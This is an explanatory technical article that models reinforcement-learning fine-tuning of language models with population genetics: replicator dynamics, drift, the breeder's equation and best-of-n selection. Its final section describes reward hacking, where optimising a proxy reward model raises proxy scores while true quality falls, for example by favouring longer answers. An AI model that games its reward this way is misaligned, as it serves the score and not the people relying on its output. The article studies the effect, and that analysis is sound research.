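# Sampled answers as an evolving population in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

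## Training on a model's own answers, and the terms borrowed from population genetics

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from its own answers. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, and usually then on worked examples. In the reinforcement stage, the model produces several answers to each prompt, a scoring program rates them, and an optimiser changes the network's numerical weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more frequent.

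A plant breeder does something similar by growing a varied crop, keeping seed from the best plants and sowing it again. Population genetics is the mathematical study of how such selection changes the frequencies of inherited types, and much of it deals with small populations, where chance can matter as much as merit. Fine-tuning has small populations too, since a training run may sample only a handful of answers to a prompt before it changes the model. Results from population genetics could therefore explain a good deal about fine-tuning, if sampled answers do behave like an evolving population.

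### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning before the final result. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a generate–evaluate–update loop. At each step, the training program takes a batch of prompts and samples G rollouts for each, where G is the group size. For example, 64 prompts with a group size of 16 produce 1,024 rollouts. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, its reward. The program converts the rewards into advantages, which are positive or negative weights that depend on how each rollout's reward compares with a baseline. It then uses the advantages to update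 the policy, and the new policy generates the next batch of rollouts. In the basic form of the loop, the program discards the old rollouts after the update because they came from the previous version of the policy.

Generating answers takes up a large share of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took from roughly 70% to over 90% of the step when the update had to wait for every answer to finish. In their own measurements it took 49%, or 58% with long chains of reasoning. The number of rollouts for each prompt therefore depends on budget as well as statistics, and can't be made arbitrarily large.

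When a problem has a checkable answer, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects the model's answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) mentions unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers. Where no such program exists, developers use human preferences or a reward model, a second network trained to predict quality. With a verifier, the reward is typically 1 or 0, and each prompt has a pass rate p, the probability that a single rollout passes. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines the model's success probability on a question in this way.

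An answer is "high-scoring" only according to the checker used, and the choice of checker can greatly change how many answers are kept. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Bespoke Labs filtered answers that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written for a training set. With a rule-based checker, 25% of the examples remained, compared with 73% when another language model judged the mathematics answers.

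### What an update does to the probability of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Long answers therefore have small probabilities even when each token is highly probable. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Raising each token's probability by half a percentage point, to 0.985, raises the answer's probability to about 4.9%, making it nearly three times as frequent.

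Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to differentiate. It also makes changes proportional, so going from 1% to 2% is the same step in log-probability as going from 10% to 20%. To raise an answer's log-probability, the optimiser adjusts the weights so that the answer's tokens, taken together, become more probable at their positions. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so when one token gains probability, the others at that position lose the same amount in total. Another answer with the same opening tends to gain probability too, but only from the tokens before the two diverge.

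Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples raises the probability of every answer in a fixed data set with equal weight, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of sampled answers with unequal weights. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives a formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move. The formula averages over rollouts, and each rollout contributes a sum over its tokens of the gradient of the token's log-probability times the token's advantage. The update makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the only reward is for the finished answer, every token in a rollout can get the same advantage. This is crude, because a false start that the model corrected ten lines later gets as much credit as the correction.

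### What selection needs

Training a model on its own answers clearly resembles natural selection, but borrowing equations from population genetics needs a stronger basis than resemblance. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the usual test, which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates) and heritability (parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations). A population will evolve while all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

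Lewontin's conditions require a correlation between parents and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission can satisfy them without genes. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals do not have to be organisms. Lewontin cites experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme. When the mixture contained an inhibitor, a mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant's advantage depended on the inhibitor.

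Rollouts meet the condition of variation because the program samples them at random, and the condition of differential fitness whenever their rewards differ. The reward function plays the same role as the inhibitor in the test tube, since changing it changes which answers succeed. Heritability is less straightforward because rollouts have no offspring. The program uses each rollout once and deletes it, so anything passed to the next batch passes through the network's weights. This can still meet Lewontin's condition, which requires only that the next generation resemble the successful members of the last, but how closely the next batch resembles the successful rollouts has to be measured.

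### The breeder's equation

Lewontin's conditions determine whether a population will change. Breeders use the equation R = h²S to predict how far the mean of a trait will move in one generation. The selection differential, S, is the mean of the selected parents minus the mean of the whole population they came from. The response, R, is the mean of the offspring minus that same population mean. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes, the part parents reliably pass on.

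Groen Kennisnet's *An example*, from a Dutch wiki on animal breeding, gives realistic figures for beef cattle. Growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 kg a day and a heritability of 0.35, and the farmer breeds from the best two-thirds of the cows. For a normally distributed trait, the mean of the top two-thirds is 0.54 standard deviations above the herd mean, a figure called the selection intensity. So S = 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108 kg a day. If the farmer picks bulls just as strictly, the calves should outgrow the old herd by R = 0.35 × 0.108, or about 0.038 kg a day. The calves don't inherit roughly two-thirds of their parents' superiority, because it came from good pasture, luck and gene combinations that mating breaks up. Walsh (2023) points out in *Short-Term Selection Response* that S is an average over both sexes, so the gain halves if the bulls are taken at random.

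The equation's prediction was close in at least one clean test. Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection* describes how G. A. Clayton and colleagues took fruit flies with an average of 35.3 bristles on the abdomen and bred from a group that averaged 40.6. They had already estimated the heritability at 0.52, so they predicted an average of 38.1 bristles in the next generation, and the actual average was 37.9.

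Stricter selection brings diminishing returns. By Walsh's figures, selection intensity is 0.80 when the top half is kept and 2.67 when only the top 1% is kept, so keeping one-fiftieth as many raises the intensity a little over threefold. If heritability (h²) is small, the response is small however strict the selection. Heritability also varies with conditions. *Heritability and Repeatability* puts it at about 0.35 for milk yield in well-managed herds and 0.20 in badly managed ones, where differences in care mask genetic differences.

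Cattle are a slightly misleading comparison because rollouts do not mate, and cloned plants are a better one. For clones, Walsh replaces h² with the broad-sense heritability H², which counts all genetic differences, including those that come from favorable combinations of genes. Selecting the best clones then gives a bigger response in a single generation than crossing would, but it leaves much less variation for later generations.

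### Drift, and the size of a population

The breeder's equation gives an expected change. In a finite population, the actual change varies around that expectation because some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their type. This is called drift, and the standard model of it is the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher.

A Wright–Fisher population has a constant size N. Each member of the next generation copies the type of an individual drawn at random, with replacement, from the current generation. If a type has frequency p now, its frequency in the next generation has expected value p and variance p(1 − p)/N. When the type is "correct answers", p is also the pass rate. For a type at 25% in a population of N = 16, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 14% or a rise to 36% in one generation is unremarkable.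 With N = 1,600, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Rare types are the most likely to be lost. A type that starts at 5% has a 44% chance of leaving no copies among 16 draws, and in this model a lost type can return only through mutation. If left to run long enough, the process ends in fixation, in which one type has replaced all the others. When types are equally fit, each one's chance of fixation equals its current frequency.

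Drift can eliminate even a type that is fitter than its rivals. If a type at a middling frequency has a proportional reproductive advantage s in a population of size N, selection mostly determines the outcome when s is much larger than 1/N, and drift mostly determines it when s is much smaller. With 16 individuals, the border is around an advantage of 6%, which would be very large in most of biology.

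Geneticists describe a real population by its effective size, N_e, which is the size of an ideal population with random reproduction that would drift at the same rate. N_e is usually smaller than the head count. In a herd of 100 cows and 10 bulls, for example, half of every calf's genes come from one of only ten animals, and the standard formula for unequal numbers of males and females gives an N_e of 4 × 100 × 10 / 110, or about 36. A population also drifts faster when a few parents have most of the young, for the same reason.

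Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the Wright–Fisher model to fine-tuning. They treat the policy as a list of probabilities, one for every possible answer up to some maximum length. They show that in a continuous-time limit the randomness of finite batches takes the Wright–Fisher form, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p) divided by the number of sampled answers, where p is an answer's probability. Their derivation assumes that each answer has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a real network, so the result is best taken as a reason to expect drift and a first estimate of its size.

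### The correspondences

Other papers have drawn similar parallels between evolution and reinforcement learning. At the most basic level, *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) equates picking an individual at random from a population with sampling an action from a policy with the same frequencies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) extends the comparison to dynamics. It pairs the replicator equation, the biologists' formula for types growing in proportion to their fitness, with a policy update in the limit of very small steps. The corresponding terms for sampled answers are as follows.

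| Population genetics | Fine-tuning | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Rollout | It leaves no offspring of its own |
| Type | Answer type: a class of rollouts that solve the prompt in the same way | Researchers decide what counts as "the same way" |
| Fitness | Reward, or the advantage computed from it | An advantage can be negative; a number of offspring cannot |
| Generation | Training step | Some systems still train on rollouts from older versions of the policy, so generations overlap |
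| Population | The policy's distribution over answers to a prompt, of which the rollouts are a finite sample | The word can mean the distribution or the sample |

Each prompt has a population of its own, because the probabilities of answers add up to one separately for every prompt.

The population in the last row can mean either the model's distribution over answers or the sample drawn from it. The distribution contains every answer the model could give, each at its exact frequency, including a type with a probability of 1%. A sample of perhaps 16 rollouts will miss that type 85% of the time. A missed type remains in the policy and may be drawn at the next step, whereas a type lost in the Wright–Fisher model cannot return. Chance enters through the sample, because the update uses only the answers drawn. Effective population size therefore concerns the sample. It is the number of ideal random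 draws that would cause as much random change in the policy's frequencies as the actual update does.

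## Why reinforcing sampled answers follows the equation for natural selection

The replicator equation describes natural selection among types that copy themselves. Each type grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to how far its fitness is above or below the population's average. A fine-tuning update follows this equation exactly if the optimiser limits each step by how far the policy's probabilities move. Most training programs take a plain gradient step instead, which gives an extra advantage to types that are already common.

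### Deriving the replicator equation

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the policy's answers fall into a finite number of answer types. Type i has frequency p_i, and every rollout of that type gets the same advantage A_i. An update that simply maximised the average advantage would put all the probability on the best type at once. That would be reckless in practice, because a program estimates advantages from a handful of rollouts. A standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The new frequencies q_i are then the ones that maximise

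Σ q_i A_i − (1/η) Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first sum is the average advantage under the new frequencies. The second is the KL divergence of the new frequencies from the old ones, which measures how far the distribution has moved. The step size η sets the trade-off between them, and a small η penalizes movement heavily.

The frequencies must add up to one, so the solution needs a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each q_i to zero gives

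A_i − (1/η)(ln(q_i / p_i) + 1) − λ = 0

Only A_i and the ratio q_i / p_i differ between types. It follows that ln(q_i / p_i) equals ηA_i plus a constant, and the constant is whatever makes the frequencies add up to one:

new p_i = p_i exp(ηA_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(ηA_j)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this step for sampled answers grouped into modes of reasoning. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same penalised maximisation as an idealised form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

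The formula is already a model of selection with separate generations. Each individual of type i leaves offspring in proportion to exp(ηA_i), and the denominator keeps the population size constant. The exponential also removes one mismatch between advantage and fitness, because exp(ηA_i) is positive, as fitness must be, even when the advantage is negative.

For a small step, exp(ηA_i) is approximately 1 + ηA_i, and the denominator is approximately 1 + ηĀ, where Ā is the mean advantage over the whole distribution. The change in p_i is then about ηp_i(A_i − Ā). With time t counted in training steps, the limit is the replicator equation:

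dp_i/dt = ηp_i(A_i − Ā)

If the advantage is the reward r_i minus the mean reward r̄, then Ā is zero and the bracket is r_i − r̄. Any other baseline gives the same result, because a constant added to every advantage cancels.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) shows that when rewards are fixed, the ratio of type i to type j is multiplied by exp(η(r_i − r_j)t), with the step size η added here. Two types with the same reward therefore keep their starting ratio. Types with equal rewards can also be pooled into one type without changing the equation, so it does not matter how finely a researcher divides the correct answers. A type with a frequency of exactly zero stays at zero, because selection only multiplies existing frequencies.

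Fine-tuning programs often add a different KL penalty, which measures the distance from a frozen reference model instead of the current policy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* shows the effect of this penalty under a suitable kind of gradient.

In this 2025 paper, the dynamics still follow the replicator equation, but a type's fitness is its reward r_i minus β ln(p_i / ref_i), where p_i is its current frequency, ref_i is its frequency in the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from that model. A type's fitness falls as its frequency rises above ref_i, so selection stops before any type takes over the population, at frequencies proportional to ref_i exp(r_i / β).

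### Mean reward rises with the variance of reward

The replicator equation also determines how fast the model improves. Mean reward is Σ p_i r_i. If each type's reward is fixed, only the frequencies change, and

dr̄/dt = Σ r_i · ηp_i(r_i − r̄) = η Var(r)

Mean reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the step size η times the variance of reward among the policy's answers. This corresponds to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In breeders' terms, the selection differential for reward is η times the variance, so the selection intensity is η times the standard deviation.

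If the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the model solves the prompt half the time. At a pass rate of 99% it is about 0.01, so improvement is about 25 times slower than at the peak. If the model always or never solves the prompt, the variance is zero and selection has no effect, because every answer gets the same reward.

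The same calculation works for any fixed trait of an answer, such as its length. The trait's mean changes at a rate of η times its covariance with reward, which biologists know as a simple case of the Price equation. If longer answers pass more often, the average answer gets longer even though the verifier doesn't measure length.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a result of this kind for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. To a first approximation, each update changes entropy by −η times the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the model's common answers are also its better ones, and rises in the opposite case. The paper applies the result to a training method that rewards the model's confidence, measured as average log-probability per token. This reward is strongly correlated with log-probability by construction,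 so entropy falls with each update.

### The extra factor in an ordinary gradient step

A neural network does not store frequencies directly. It computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In the simplest model of fine-tuning, each answer type has its own logit z_i, and p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Under softmax, raising z_i raises p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on mean reward gives the ordinary gradient:

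∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i(r_i − r̄)

The right-hand side looks like the replicator equation, and it is easy to conclude that the two processes are the same. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out the parallel precisely: the gradient update to the logits has the same form as the replicator update to the probabilities. But a logit is not a probability. To produce replicator dynamics, each logit has to move by η(r_i − r̄), with no p_i in front. When the logits move by ηp_i(r_i − r̄) instead, softmax multiplies by frequency a second time, and the result is

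dp_i/dt = ηp_i[p_i(r_i − r̄) − Σ_j p_j²(r_j − r̄)]

The two factors of frequency have separate causes. A common type appears in more rollouts, so its logit gets more pushes. A push of a given size then changes the type's probability roughly in proportion to its current frequency, at least while the type is rare. In a biological population, a common type also has more parents, but each parent has the same expected number of offspring as a parent of an equally fit rare type. With the ordinary gradient, the common type grows faster per individual than an equally fit rare type.

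Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe the difference as an additional frequency term that modulates learning, and they show the harm it can do when rewards change. In their example, matching pennies, the learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action that forfeits the round. The ordinary gradient first drives tails down to a low probability. After the switch, tails wins, but its logit rises slowly because the update is multiplied by that low probability. The learner's regret, its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. With Hedge, a discrete-time equivalent of the replicator equation, regret stayed constant.

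The delay can be very long for a rare type. If one correct type starts at 0.1% and competes with one wrong type, with a step size of 0.5, it takes about 14 steps to reach 50% under the replicator equation and about 1,000 under the ordinary gradient.

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm so that it pushes each logit by its advantage and skips the derivative through softmax. They prove that this is equivalent to using a natural gradient at the softmax output. (The name is unrelated to natural selection.) The ordinary gradient is the direction of fastest improvement for a given amount of change in the logits, and the natural gradient is the same thing for a given amount of change in the probability distribution. Raising the logit of a very rare type by one unit hardly changes the distribution, so it counts as a small step under the natural gradient.

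In tests with small neural networks, the modified algorithm converged faster than the ordinary gradient on two simplified forms of poker and the card game Goofspiel. The program could compute an update for every available action in these games, the largest of which has 2,124 distinct situations, but no program can score every answer that a language model might write. Dividing each sampled answer's weight by the answer's probability would remove the extra factor on average, but it would give rare answers enormous weights and make training very noisy.

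The same paper also shows why the ordinary policy gradient approximates the replicator equation. The program could calculate the frequencies that a small replicator step would produce and use them as a target. Adjusting the logits until the policy matched this target would reproduce the replicator step. A single gradient step towards the target gives the ordinary policy gradient, which covers only part of the distance and leaves rare types proportionally further behind.

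Rad and colleagues draw the same distinction for group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a fine-tuning method that compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. They write J(p) for the matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. Their equation for GRPO is dp/dt = ηJ(p)²A, and their equation for the KL-regularised version is dp/dt = ηJ(p)A, which is the replicator equation. They still describe GRPO as a form of natural selection, but only by making a type's fitness depend on its frequency.

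The label "GRPO with KL regularization" could mislead a practitioner. The penalty in the derivation measures distance from the current policy, and the program solves the penalised problem exactly. Adding a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model and then taking an ordinary gradient step changes the fitnesses but does not remove the extra factor of frequency.

### One step worked both ways

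Suppose a prompt has one wrong answer type with frequency 0.6 and two correct types with frequencies 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, so the mean reward is 0.4 and the advantages are −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The step size is 0.5.

The replicator step multiplies each frequency by exp(0.5 × reward), which is 1 for the wrong type and 1.649 for the correct ones. The results are 0.600, 0.495 and 0.165, and dividing them by their total, 1.259, gives the new frequencies. The ordinary gradient step changes the logits by 0.5 × frequency × advantage, or −0.12, 0.09 and 0.03. Multiplying the frequencies by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.532, 0.328 and 0.103, which add up to 0.963.

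| | Reward | Start | After replicator step | After ordinary gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 0 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 0.552 |
| Common correct type | 1 | 0.300 | 0.393 | 0.341 |
| Rare correct type | 1 | 0.100 | 0.131 | 0.107 |
| Pass rate | | 0.400 | 0.524 | 0.448 |
| Common to rare correct | | 3.00 to 1 | 3.00 to 1 | 3.19 to 1 |

The replicator step raises both correct types by 31%, while the ordinary gradient step raises the common one by about 14% and the rare one by about 7%. The variance of reward is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the variance rule predicts that the pass rate will rise by 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The replicator step raises it by 0.124, which is close to the prediction. The rule does not hold for the ordinary gradient step, which raises the pass rate by only 0.048.

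The ordinary gradient step's effect on the ratio looks milder than it is because the step is smaller overall. With a step size of about 1.28, one ordinary gradient step raises the pass rate to 0.524, and the ratio becomes about 3.5 to 1.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that among components with the same top reward, the ordinary gradient steadily increases the ratio of a more common component to a rarer one as training continues. Applied to this example with very small steps, their solution gives a ratio of about 8 to 1 at a 90% pass rate and 24 to 1 at 99%. The natural gradient would keep it at 3 to 1.

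Ahmadi and colleagues call the replicator equation an idealised simplification of policy-gradient training, and justify using it by arguing that both dynamics concentrate probability on the highest-scoring types. That argument holds when scores differ. But a pass-or-fail verifier gives every correct type the same score, and the replicator and policy-gradient equations then make different predictions about which correct types survive, and therefore about how varied the model's answers will be.

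### Where real training departs from the model

Both equations assume a single prompt, answer types that can move independently, and exact averages over all the answers the policy might give, but real training meets none of these assumptions.

One network answers all the prompts in a training run, so reinforcing its answers to some prompts can change its answers to others. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They first trained it to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A but fell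 from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B.

The experiment supports the basic prediction that reinforcement changes the proportions of behaviours a model already has. It also shows that selection on one set of prompts can change the population of answers to a different set. It does not test the extra factor of frequency, because Alice and Bob started at nearly equal frequencies and earned different rewards on the training questions.

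Independent movement is a strong assumption, because a language model has logits for tokens, not for answer types. It computes those logits from weights that all answers share, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The ordinary-gradient equation is especially sensitive to this assumption, because the speed of learning it predicts depends on how a researcher divides the answers into types. Suppose that the wrong type has a frequency of 0.6, and the other 0.4 belongs either to one correct type or to ten correct types at 0.04 each. Under the replicator equation, the pass rate initially rises at 0.24η in both cases. Under the ordinary gradient, with one logit for each type, it initially rises at 0.115η in the first case and 0.063η in the second. A real network may well still tend to favour common answers, but we should not expect the exact factor of p_i to carry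 over.

Exact averages would require infinitely many rollouts. With a finite group, the update is subject to drift, and Rad and colleagues also find that this drift has the Wright–Fisher form. In the three-type example, a group of 16 rollouts contains no answer of the rare correct type about 19% of the time. The sample then provides no direct evidence that this type earns a reward, and any change in its frequency is a side effect of changes to the other two types.

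## Best-of-n sampling: one round of truncation selection

Best-of-n sampling improves the answers a user sees without changing the model. A program samples n answers to a prompt, scores each with a verifier or a reward model, returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest. Because this involves selection but no inheritance, it is useful for measuring the strength of selection without the added effects of training.

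In truncation selection, breeders let only the individuals above a cut-off become parents. Best-of-n sampling does this with n sampled answers, setting the cut-off so that only the best one survives. Evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by breeding candidate solutions in a computer, use the same procedure under the name of tournament selection: the program draws a few individuals at random from the population and keeps the best. Best-of-n is truncation selection if the population is the n sampled answers, of which it keeps one nth, and a single tournament with n entrants if the population is the policy's whole distribution.

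Either way, there is no next generation, because the network's weights don't change and the next request starts from the same distribution. In breeder's equation terms, best-of-n has a selection differential S but no response R, unless a developer fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

### How strong the selection is

Suppose the scores are accurate and normally distributed. The selection intensity, in standard deviations, is then the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 this is 1/√π, or about 0.56. The values below for larger n come from numerical integration. The KL divergence is that of the returned answers' distribution from the policy's, and the win rate is the probability that the returned answer outscores a single fresh sample.

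| n | Selection intensity | Intensity of keeping the top 1/n of an infinite population | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 3.17 | 98% |

A breeder who keeps the top quarter of a very large herd gets a selection intensity of 1.27, but keeping the best of four sampled answers gives only 1.03 on average. The intensity is lower because the best of four random answers need not be in the policy's top quarter. All four fall below it with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

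The gains from drawing more answers shrink quickly. If there are no ties, an additional answer beats the n already drawn with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of scores. Going from 1 answer to 4 takes three more samples and adds 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 takes 48 more and adds 0.58. For very large n, the intensity grows like √(2 ln n), but this formula is still much too high at n = 64, where it gives 2.88.

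A normal distribution describes the scores of a pass-or-fail verifier poorly. With a perfect verifier, best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 10%, that is 34% for n = 4, 81% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 64. Once the sample contains one correct answer, further samples add nothing, so the intensity cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at a pass rate of 10% and 1 at 50%.

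### The cost in KL divergence

To derive the KL column, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. For a single sample, u is uniform. The best of n falls below a given u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's percentile is nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the frequency of an answer at percentile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

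KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. The win rate needs even less work. Among n + 1 random answers, each is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

Best-of-n takes one line of code, and when rewards are normally distributed it achieves over 90% of the largest gain possible at its divergence, for every size in the table. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, with such rewards, no policy at a divergence of K nats can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. The exponential reweighting behind the replicator equation reaches this limit exactly. At the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, the limit is 1.13 and best-of-4 gains 1.03. At the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, the limit is 2.52 and best-of-64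 gains 2.34.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases.

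The derivation wrongly treated u as continuous, which requires every answer to have a negligible probability. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate as long as n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one, so that the sample rarely contains the same answer twice. Long chains of reasoning should easily meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. When Google's Gemma 9B model was given prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at an n of about 20.

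Ties also make the KL formula overestimate the divergence. With a pass-or-fail verifier and random tie-breaking, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/p), where p is the pass rate, however large n becomes. A pass rate of one half reproduces the counterexample. The win rate formula n/(n + 1) is an upper bound too. In the two-output model, the actual win rate levels off at 75%, because two good answers tie. Since the KL formula overestimates the divergence, published comparisons that rely on it make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

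Beirami and colleagues also analyse a program that keeps sampling until an answer clears a fixed threshold, which is truncation selection from an infinite population. If a share w of the original model's answers clears the threshold, the program needs 1/w samples on average, its divergence from the original model is ln(1/w), and its win rate is 1 − w/2. Setting w = 0.4 matches the 80% win rate of best-of-4. The program then needs only 2.5 samples on average instead of 4, but it diverges further from the original model, by 0.92 nats instead of 0.64.

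### Selecting on an imperfect score

So far the score has been the thing the developer wants. A reward model's score is only a proxy for it, and breeders have long had the same difficulty, since they often select on a trait they can measure in order to improve one they can't. If the two traits are jointly normal, the gain in the wanted trait is

gain = selection intensity × correlation × standard deviation of the wanted trait

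When the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, best-of-16 improves true quality by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 when the correlation is perfect. Better scoring can replace a lot of sampling. Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 at n = 16 improves quality as much as raising n from 16 to 64 at a correlation of 0.6.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest version, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. When both parts are normal, the expected true superiority of a selected answer is its proxy superiority times

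variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

This ratio corresponds to heritability, h², in R = h²S. If it is one half, half of the winner's apparent superiority is real and half is scoring error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.

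In experiments, true quality often doesn't rise with n. The account above predicts that it must, because selection intensity rises with n while the correlation and the standard deviation stay fixed. It therefore implies that more sampling may be wasteful but is never harmful.

### Where the linear account fails

Gao and colleagues could measure the failure because they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, and then ran best-of-n using the small models' scores. As n grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

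gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up in a further experiment that went to n = 60,000.

The linear account roughly predicts the term αd, because selection intensity grows almost in proportion to d. It omits the term βd², which makes the gold score peak at d = α/(2β). The coefficients fitted to best-of-n do not apply to reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same proxy gain, and its gold score followed a different curve.

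A correlation averages over typical answers, but a large n returns untypical ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to this difference and use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will score longer answers higher even at extremes where extra length no longer helps.

Khalaf and colleagues isolated this effect in an artificial experiment. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even with the reversal limited to the top 5%, a tuned, gentler form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from around n = 50. The size of n matters so much because the best of 4 answers falls in the misleading 5% about 19% of the time, while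 the best of 50 does so 92% of the time.

Soft best-of-n is a gentler form that picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). When λ is zero, the scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues show that true reward is at a turning point when it has zero covariance with the proxy percentile among the answers returned at the current λ. The linear account therefore still holds for each small increase in selection, which changes true reward in proportion to a covariance, as in the Price equation. But that covariance changes as selection proceeds, so the value measured on unselected answers may have the wrong sign by the end.

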